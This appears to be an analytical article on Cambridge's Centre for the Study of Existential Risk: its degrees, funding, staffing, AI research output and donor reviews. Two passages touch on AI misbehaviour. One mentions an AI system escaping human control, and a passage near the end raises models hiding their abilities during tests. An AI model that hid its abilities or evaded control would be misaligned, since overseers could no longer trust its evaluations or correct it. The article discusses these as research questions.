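The original syllabus covered five dangers, listed in CSER's *Course Content* as AI, biosecurity, environmental change, natural catastrophes and nuclear security. Students also studied what makes such dangers worse and how people might reduce them, and took part in a foresight exercise like those CSER runs for its own research. CSER's *About the Mphil* listed AI policy among the areas in which students would learn how policymaking works in practice.

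CSER has since replaced the course's introduction to "existential risk studies" with core modules called Fundamentals and Frontiers in Global Risk and Resilience, and students now take at least four specialist modules instead of two. The new aims, published by the University of Cambridge, still cover existential risk but do not single out AI or any other danger. The broader name may appeal more to employers who have never heard of existential risk.

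How much a student learns about AI depends mostly on the topics they choose. The dissertation counts for half of the final mark and two long essays for another 40%. A student who chose AI for all three could earn up to 90% of their marks for work on it, if the modules offered that year allowed it. Another student could learn about AI in the core modules and write about other subjects, such as volcanoes.

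AI is well represented among the teachers. The course director is Alexandru Marcoci, according to Cambridge Advance Online's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*. He had left a research post at CSER and later returned as an assistant professor. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci* gives his full title as Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (AI). He can also teach students interested in AI policy how officials use research, which he saw as a policy fellow in the security and online harms directorate of the government's technology department. That fellowship began in 2025 and has since ended.

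### The new posts and how long they last

Charlotte Hammer, the epidemiologist who joined in January 2025, holds a similar post in health security. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) advertised a third in December 2025, with a salary of £47,389 to £59,966. The successful candidate could bring a new subject to CSER or add to an existing one. The suggested subjects included technologies that might transform society, international security and the breakdown of global systems, so the post could go to another AI researcher but did not have to.

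The assistant professorship is not permanent. The University of Cambridge had money for three years "in the first instance", according to its *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*. CSER's research posts still depend on grants. In June 2026 the university advertised for a research associate, funded by the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, to study environmental risks. The table compares these posts with the directorship and the new endowed chair.

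| Post | Money | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Director, as advertised in 2024 | source not stated | one year in the first instance |
| Assistant professor, as advertised in 2025 | source not stated | three years in the first instance |
| Research associate in environmental risk | Grantham Foundation | until 30 September 2028 |
| Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk | endowment | no end date |

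The short contracts could become a problem for the PhD. A full-time student who starts in October 2027 will need a supervisor until 2030 or 2031. The newest assistant professor was due to start by September 2026 with three years of funding, which would run out by September 2029. Cambridge would then have to extend the post or find the student another supervisor. The degrees have given CSER a good argument for permanent lecturers, but the university has not fully accepted it yet.

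### Inside the Institute for Technology and Humanity

CSER is now part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which belongs to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities. ITH supports research and teaching on how technology changes society and the environment. It also advertises jobs at CSER. A small research centre would find it hard to run admissions, examinations and recruitment by itself.

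The arrangement also helps with the shortage of support staff that CSER had in its early years. A CSER staff list published near the end of Connelly's directorship has 18 names. Five were administrators, including a coordinator for postgraduate students, and two of the five also managed ITH.

In return, CSER has to fit into an institute devoted to technology. This is easy for its AI researchers, who have colleagues at CFI in the same institute. Research on volcanoes or failed harvests has a less obvious place there, although ITH says its staff work on subjects from pandemics to climate change.

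### A permanent professorship

The most secure money CSER has raised came from Carl Feinberg, an American software entrepreneur and friend of CSER's co-founder Martin Rees. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* confirms that he gave a "multi-million-dollar endowment" for a Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk at the centre. Feinberg began discussing the gift with Rees and Connelly during Connelly's short time as director, and the talks continued after Amadae took over.

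A university invests an endowment and spends part of the return each year, so the money can last indefinitely. The exact size of Feinberg's gift is not public, but an endowment of $5 million, for example, would provide $200,000 a year if Cambridge spent 4% annually. Rees called the gift a step towards making CSER a permanent part of the university. One endowed chair would fund a professor in the subject even if every grant ended, but it would not pay for a team of researchers.

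The Rees Feinberg professorship appears to be vacant. The University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation*, part of its review of fundraising in 2024–25, describes the new post without naming a holder. Amadae is a professor, but as of 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae* does not give her this title. The university could solve the problem of the directorship by appointing a Rees Feinberg Professor who also runs the centre, just as Huw Price directed CSER while holding a chair in philosophy.

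The professorship is not reserved for AI either. Feinberg, the donor, worries about "AI run amok", but also about pandemics, nuclear confrontations, climate change, and floods or solar flares that could cut off a region's electricity. He hoped the gift would let CSER continue its work and "maybe even expand its scope somewhat". The university could appoint an AI specialist, but Feinberg seems to want a centre that covers a wide range of risks.

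Oxford's closure of its Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024 shows why a research centre needs a secure place in its university as well as support from donors. The institute was older than CSER, more closely associated with AI, and at one time much richer. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million for it over three years. The institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty. CSER's degrees give Cambridge a reason to keep the centre even if administrators do not admire its research. However, the Oxford institute was also part of a larger department, so joining ITH does not by itself make CSER safe.

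### Amadae's research and "computational tyranny"

Amadae studies nuclear war, climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Much of her work concerns *collective action problems*, in which everyone would benefit from cooperating but each person or country has a reason not to. AI companies that race one another face a similar problem. At Helsinki she led a project on food and the climate under a €2.75 million European research grant. Her team created a community cryptocurrency that tracked the wider benefits of sustainable choices, which ordinary prices don't reflect.

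She is also writing a book about what she calls "computational tyranny", the way digital media increasingly surround people's communication and social relationships. If a few digital systems largely determine what people read and whom they talk to, a society may become worse at noticing dangers, agreeing that they are real and making its leaders act. This could happen even if every system works exactly as its owner intended, so the concern is different from the fear that an AI system will escape human control.

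The idea fits well with CSER's earlier work on propaganda and on why people fail to prevent disasters, but it is hard to test because digital media can help people organise against a danger as well as distract them from it. Researchers would need to show that the overall effect is harmful. The idea will be more useful to CSER if it leads to specific predictions, such as which kinds of online system make a country slower to respond to a pandemic.

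### AI and nuclear weapons

CSER worked on nuclear risk before Amadae became director. It held a workshop on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems in 2018, and in 2022 it advised governments and international organisations on the nuclear risks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Amadae and CSER's Shahar Avin had also written a chapter, "Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons, computers and people", for a book on AI and nuclear risk by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

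AI could increase the danger wherever these three meet. Better analysis of satellite images might help one country find another's missiles, which would tempt the second country to fire them before it lost them. An attacker might use AI to break into the computers that warn of incoming missiles. A fake video of a president announcing a strike might mislead people in a crisis, even if nobody had tampered with the weapons or the warning system. Requiring a human to make the final decision would help little in the last case, because that person would be relying on false information.

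Time pressure makes these problems worse. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae pointed out that leaders may have only about 15 minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. She feared that they might "default to AI systems", some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. A leader with no time to check a recommendation may simply accept it, so formal human control could mean little in practice.

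The argument about time is stronger than the one about escalation. An AI model's choices in a simulated crisis may depend on how researchers describe the situation, and a newer model may choose differently. But fifteen minutes is too short for careful thought whichever model a leader uses. The safest response may therefore be to give leaders more time, for instance by taking missiles off high alert. That would also reduce the danger from ordinary false alarms.

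Amadae made these comments at the launch of a textbook and online course that CSER developed with the University of Helsinki. *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences* is written for ordinary citizens and covers alliances, possible cyberattacks on warhead facilities, and the need for the public to take part in decisions about nuclear weapons. Many of the researchers and arms control experts who worked on these weapons during the Cold War have died, and Amadae wanted to pass on their knowledge.

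She also said that Britain may have violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by reacquiring American-designed B61-12 bombs for its aircraft. NATO governments have long argued that their nuclear sharing arrangements comply with the treaty because the United States keeps control of its weapons. Her criticism may make some British officials less willing to listen to CSER, but a centre that avoided every dispute with the government would be of little use to the citizens the textbook is meant for. The book is free to download, so it can reach far more people than the MPhil.

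## Did a wider portfolio weaken the AI work?

CSER's AI output held steady until at least mid-2020, as its research on climate, biology and systemic risk grew. If that research had crowded out AI, the centre should have published less on AI or employed fewer AI researchers. After mid-2020, most of the AI work went through AI:FAR, so whether CSER's AI work weakened depends on how much of that programme's work one credits to the centre.

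### Papers on AI since 2018

In the counts below, a paper is about AI if its main subject is what AI systems do, how to make them safe or how to govern them. This includes papers on AI in farming, decision theory for advanced AI and automated targeting of individuals. It excludes a review of systemic risk that discusses AI in one section, and papers that only use machine learning as a research tool. A paper that covers both AI and other subjects counts either fully or not at all.

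CSER described its new publications in reports to its Management Board. The table uses the reports written in late 2018 and spring 2019, the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) and the *Report Jan June 2020* (2020).

| Period | Papers | About AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to October 2018 | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| November 2018 to March 2019 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| October 2019 to February 2020 | 12, including reports | 3 | 25% |
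| January to June 2020 | 7 | at least 4 | at least 57% |

The share varies a lot because the numbers are small. The four AI papers in the last row all came from one conference on AI and ethics. With the rows combined in pairs, AI accounts for 7 of 19 papers (about 37%) in the first two periods and at least 7 of 19 in the last two. The share did not fall in these years, although CSER was hiring people to study food, volcanoes and climate policy.

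For later years the best source is the list of academic papers published by AI:FAR. It leaves out most of CSER's other research, so it gives a figure for AI volume but not for the centre's AI share. These are the totals without duplicates and reprints:

| Year | Works listed | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 9 |
| 2020 | 14 | 13 |
| 2021 | 14 | 14 |
| 2022 | 11 | 10 |
| 2023 | 19 | 14 |
| 2024 | 12 | 11 |
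| 2025 | 17 | 14 |

The programme has thus produced between 10 and 14 works on AI every year since 2020, but it belongs to both CSER and CFI. One could give all the credit to CSER, which recruited for the programme under its own name in *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*, give it all to CFI, where the programme's leader now works, or split it equally. One could also credit CSER only with papers that had at least one author with a post there at the time.

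| AI works credited to CSER | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All of AI:FAR's | 14 | 14 |
| Half of AI:FAR's | 7 | 7 |
| None of AI:FAR's | 0 | 0 |
| Only those with an author in post at CSER | 10 | 1 |

Only the last method shows the change. In 2021 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield, Matthijs Maas and John Burden all worked at CSER, and ten of the 14 papers have at least one of them as an author. By January 2025 CSER listed Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden among its alumni. The only qualifying paper from 2025, by Maurice Chiodo and colleagues, is about systems in which a person must check or approve what a machine does. A second paper, with Alexandru Marcoci as an author, would have qualified, but it came out when he was between posts at CSER.

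This figure slightly understates CSER's work on AI. Its staff also write about AI outside the programme, and their affiliations are not always clear. An international statement on AI safety research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote in 2025 still listed him at CSER. Even so, the centre's own AI output has clearly fallen, while the joint programme's has not.

AI had also become less prominent in CSER's publicity. None of the 12 headlines that CSER posted between late May and early October 2024 mentioned AI. Several were about nuclear weapons, and others about trade, volcanoes and ecosystem collapse.

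These counts don't measure quality. The 2024 report on computing power and a study of AI in Brazilian news each count as one work. So does *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a very large test of language models from 2022, although Burden was only one of its hundreds of authors. A centre could double its number of AI works by joining more such collaborations, without doing much more research.

### Researchers on AI

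In summer 2016, one of CSER's seven researchers below the directors worked mainly on AI. In January 2025, CSER's *Risks from Artificial Intelligence* listed four current or incoming staff: an assistant professor due to start that April, an academic project manager, a senior research associate and a research associate. CSER then had about 14 staff, including the incoming professor but not the administrators. If all four worked mainly on AI, they made up 29% of the staff, compared with 14% of the researchers in 2016. The 29% is probably too high, since CSER may have listed people under AI who spent most of their time on something else.

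By 2026 the number was smaller. Avin, whom the Institute for Technology and Humanity still listed under CSER that May, and Marcoci both work mainly on AI. Chiodo and the research associate who studies AI in pandemic preparedness work on both AI and other subjects. Counting each of these last two as half gives CSER the equivalent of three AI researchers. Including Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, who work on AI:FAR at CFI, brings the total to six, or four and a half if they are split equally between the two centres.

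CSER therefore has more AI researchers than it did in 2016 by any of these methods, but probably fewer than in 2021.

### What reviewers told donors

A writer who uses the name Larks has published yearly reviews of AI safety organisations since 2016 to help donors decide where to give, comparing what each organisation produced with what it spent. In one of the earlier reviews, Larks thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley was making a long-shot bet on its own view of AI but that nobody could replace it. Larks called the work of CSER and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American group, "more mainstream". A donation to CSER would make less difference if others were likely to do similar work.

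Larks was particularly impressed by how much the American group produced on a far smaller budget. That group also studies many kinds of risk, so the comparison is a criticism of CSER's costs more than of its breadth.

Larks returned to CSER in the review for 2021 and discussed five of its AI papers. Larks called Shin-Shin Hua and Belfield's study of competition law "excellent", praise that few papers received, but was less enthusiastic about the relevance of some of the others. One was about near-term effects of AI. The examples in Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark's proposal for government monitoring were also all near-term, though Larks assumed that the aim was to prepare for more advanced systems.

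Larks also cited Nuño Sempere, who had evaluated several similar organisations in 2021. Sempere suggested that many of CSER's researchers were not really focused on *longtermist* work, meaning work to protect humanity's distant future. Larks had the same impression.

CSER did better on transparency. It told Larks that it had spent $854,000 in 2020 and $1.3 million in 2021, and planned to spend the same in 2022. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave no figures, because the university had temporarily banned it from raising money. The Berkeley institute disclosed its budget but kept most of its research private.

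Larks's method puts a broad centre at a disadvantage. Suppose a centre spends $1.3 million on 26 papers that cost $50,000 each, and ten of them are about AI. A reviewer who reads only the AI papers but divides the whole budget among them will conclude that they cost $130,000 each. Larks acknowledged covering CSER's other subjects only superficially, so we cannot judge from the review whether that research was good.

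However, $130,000 is the right figure for donors who care only about AI but give to the centre's general funds, because those funds pay for everything it does and most of their gift goes on work they do not value. A donor who can restrict the gift to AI should look at the cost of the AI work alone.

A reviewer can also miss work. After one review of the field's output in 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied with a list of 14 more publications by CSER's researchers. He added that the centre had written briefs on AI for the House of Lords, which were outside the review's scope.

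Sempere made a sharper criticism in 2022, after Maas published a talk about CSER's recent research. He thought some parts of the centre were fairly valuable and others "essentially dead weight". He also thought the best work in the talk might be worth more than 100 times as much as the worst. If so, the choice of project matters far more than the choice of centre. For example, if a centre has five equally expensive projects with values of 100, 30, 10, 3 and 1, a donation split equally among them does less than a third as much good as one that goes entirely to the best project.

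Sempere was giving an impression and did not say which projects he had in mind. Maas replied that he had no well-considered ranking, and added that some research might look more valuable simply because he knew it better and had explained it in more detail. Most of his talk was about AI, his own subject.

### The argument about biodiversity

Donors had already debated the drawbacks of a wider portfolio in 2019, when CSER announced online that Partha Dasgupta would lead the government's review of biodiversity. In the comments on that announcement, a reader called John asked how the loss of species could threaten humanity's survival. He argued that ecosystems usually decline gradually, which gives people time to respond, and that most of what ecosystems provide depends on local conditions. He also quoted a paper from CSER's own special issue on catastrophic risk that had found little evidence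 that biodiversity loss was an existential risk.

John's main concern was political. He argued that governments give existential risk only limited attention, so an influential person who directs some of that attention to biodiversity may do harm. On this view, Dasgupta's prominence made the problem worse.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, then co-director, largely agreed with the paper John had quoted. He said that CSER had no official position on the question and that biodiversity was a small part of its portfolio, led by a professor whose salary did not come from its grants. But he did not accept that one risk must take attention from another. Dasgupta was advising the government on a subject it already cared about. If he did this well, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued, officials would be more likely to trust others from CSER when they raised stranger subjects, and the centre's researchers would learn how policy is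 made.

He did think that people concerned with existential risk would eventually have to press governments hard on a single danger. But he said most of them would agree that it was too early to do this for AI that transforms society.

This was a reasonable defence in 2019, when few ministers were interested in advanced AI. It has weakened since 2023, because researchers no longer need a reputation in biodiversity or resilience to be heard on AI. CSER now needs people who can answer officials' questions about AI, and several such people have left. The reputation CSER built earlier may still help them wherever they work.

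### Does breadth improve research on AI?

In the talk that Sempere criticised, Maas argued that CSER's methods were distinctive, that its peer-reviewed work across many disciplines made the field more credible to policymakers, and that others could learn from its experience of influencing policy. The centre had grown to 28 people, who worked on AI, biological risk, environmental collapse and the general study of existential risk.

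One of his examples shows how expertise in another subject can help with AI. Peter Cihon, Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether countries should govern advanced AI through a single international institution or many overlapping ones. They drew on the history of other international institutions and identified six trade-offs. For instance, a single body might coordinate better but could be slow to adapt. Kemp had come to CSER from climate policy, where countries had faced the same choice for decades.

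Comparing several risks can also show what is missing for one of them. Kemp and Catherine Rhodes surveyed the international rules for eight kinds of catastrophe and two underlying causes. According to CSER, they found clusters of rules for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and chemical and biological weapons, though it was often doubtful how effective these were. For catastrophic uses of AI they found mostly gaps. Someone who studied only AI could have noticed the lack of rules but would not have known how unusual it was.

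CSER's general research on risk can also help donors. Another study from the same period examined how people estimate the probability of existential disasters. It found that no method was best for every purpose, but that people in the field often repeated numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones existed. This matters for AI because such estimates are among the main reasons donors give for funding work on AI risk before work on other risks.

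If breadth regularly improved the AI research, specialists in other risks should appear as co-authors on AI papers. AI:FAR lists 85 works on AI from 2019 to 2025, and five have an author who came to CSER mainly to study another risk. Kemp helped to write two, both on international institutions. Asaf Tzachor contributed to three: one on AI in a crisis, with Lalitha Sundaram; one on AI in farming; and one on AI in water systems, with Catherine Richards. All five appeared between 2020 and 2023.

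Five in 85 is only about 6%. The test misses any help colleagues gave one another in conversation, as well as policy submissions and large reports such as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Simon Beard co-wrote. Still, it suggests that most of the programme's papers, especially those on evaluating AI models, owed little directly to CSER's research on other risks, and that a specialist AI centre could have produced them.

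The evidence for Maas's argument is therefore mixed. The wider portfolio helped with institutions, comparisons between risks and the use of AI in particular industries. It contributed much less to the technical work, the part of the programme that has grown.

### *Democratising Risk*

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) made the opposite criticism, that the field was too narrow in its methods and values. Carla Zoe Cremer had been a visiting student at CFI and worked with CSER's researchers. She and Kemp agreed that studying global catastrophes is vital, but they argued that existing approaches were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger.

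They argued that people disagree about what makes the future good, so researchers should not assume that everyone shares their values. They also argued that the field needs more precise definitions, more complete tools for assessing risk and better ways to deal with uncertainty. They also warned that because the stakes seem so high, people may accept exceptional measures that are themselves dangerous. For example, a government that believed AI was about to destroy humanity might introduce mass surveillance to prevent it, and keep the surveillance after the danger had passed.

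The criticism applies to donors like those Larks advises. If most of the money comes from people with similar values, researchers have a reason to study the risks those people fear and to avoid questioning their assumptions. A centre with several kinds of funder, such as CSER, is less vulnerable because its researchers can disagree more freely with any one of them.

But a field can cover enough dangers and still use too narrow a range of methods. Researchers could study only AI and still consult the public, use several methods and take different values seriously. *Democratising Risk* therefore makes a stronger case for varied researchers and funders than for adding volcanoes or biodiversity to an AI centre's programme.

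A wide public discussion about values also takes time, and companies may release more powerful systems before it ends. In the meantime, researchers can work on questions that depend little on values, such as whether a model hides its abilities during a test. Cremer and Kemp are most persuasive about questions that experts alone cannot settle, such as who should control the most powerful models.

CSER took the criticism in the essay seriously. Beard and Tom Hobson included it as the second piece in an anthology on global risk that they edited in 2024.

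### The move to CFI

The creation of CFI explains much of the fall in CSER's own AI output. CFI's ten-year grant made it a natural place for AI researchers to go when their posts at CSER were ending. Ó hÉigeartaigh's research continued at CFI, within the same university institute, so CSER's work on volcanoes did not end it.

Cambridge as a whole may have lost little by this, but it was a loss for CSER, whose students and specialists in biology and nuclear weapons now have fewer AI researchers among their immediate colleagues. The two centres can still work together, but the low number of joint papers suggests that being nearby isn't enough to make them do so often.

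### Grants that ended together

CSER told Larks in 2021 that its grants would start to end in early 2022 and would all be over by mid-2024. The centre then shrank. It had 28 people in spring 2022, according to Maas, and a staff list from late 2024 had 18 names, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of staff.

CSER's AI group lost people while the whole centre was getting smaller, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI lost ground because other subjects expanded. The end of the grants does not fully explain the AI group's losses, because it affected other subjects too. AI researchers probably also had more places to go.

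Earmarked funding limited what CSER could do about it. For example, CSER could not have used the Grantham Foundation's money for environmental research to keep Burden. Posts that connect two subjects, such as the one on AI and biosecurity that the University of Cambridge advertised in 2025, let CSER do more on AI without giving up its other work.

The centre's choices are easier to judge where it had more freedom. Its first two assistant professorships went to a specialist in AI and a specialist in health security, so AI got half of these posts, a larger share than it had of CSER's researchers in 2016 or its papers in 2018–20. The centre's flexible grant from the Isaac Newton Trust seems to have paid partly for research on systemic risk. Spending that money on AI instead would have added one or two researchers at most.

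### Growth elsewhere in AI safety

When CSER hired its first researchers in 2015, few other organisations employed people to study catastrophic risks from AI. By 2021 the number of such organisations was growing quickly. Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center were founded that year, Redwood Research began publishing work on AI safety, and the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford University, partly to gain more independence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which worked mainly on AI, raised $50 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly 40 times what CSER spent that year.

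The new organisations attracted people from Cambridge and Oxford. Whittlestone left for a think tank, and Allan Dafoe, who had founded the governance centre, went to DeepMind. Specialist organisations could offer AI researchers more colleagues in their field, and often better pay or longer contracts than a university grant allowed.

In the *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the director recalled that the centre's founding premise had been speculative ten years earlier. GovAI now trains researchers and advises policymakers as well as publishing. The contributors to the international statement that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote in 2025 give a similar picture of the field. They included staff from Google DeepMind, Singapore's digital ministry, and specialist nonprofits such as METR and Transluce, which test or analyse AI systems.

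Universities still publish research on AI governance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative released at least 11 publications between late November 2025 and mid-July 2026, on subjects such as risk management and how to verify what AI chips are doing. That is slightly faster than AI:FAR's pace in 2025. Being in a university therefore does not explain why CSER has so few AI researchers of its own.

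A centre that produces the same amount of AI work each year can matter less as the field grows. Even if all 14 of AI:FAR's AI works in 2025 were counted as CSER's, they would be a much smaller share of the world's research on AI risk than 14 works would have been in 2018. CSER could not have prevented this by closing its climate and biology research. Even if it could have moved the money to AI, the money would have paid for only a few more people.

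The growth of specialist groups also changes what a broad centre can usefully add. Another CSER paper on evaluating language models now competes with work by well-funded teams that have better access to the models. Fewer people understand both AI and disease outbreaks, or both AI and nuclear weapons, and CSER still employs some of them.
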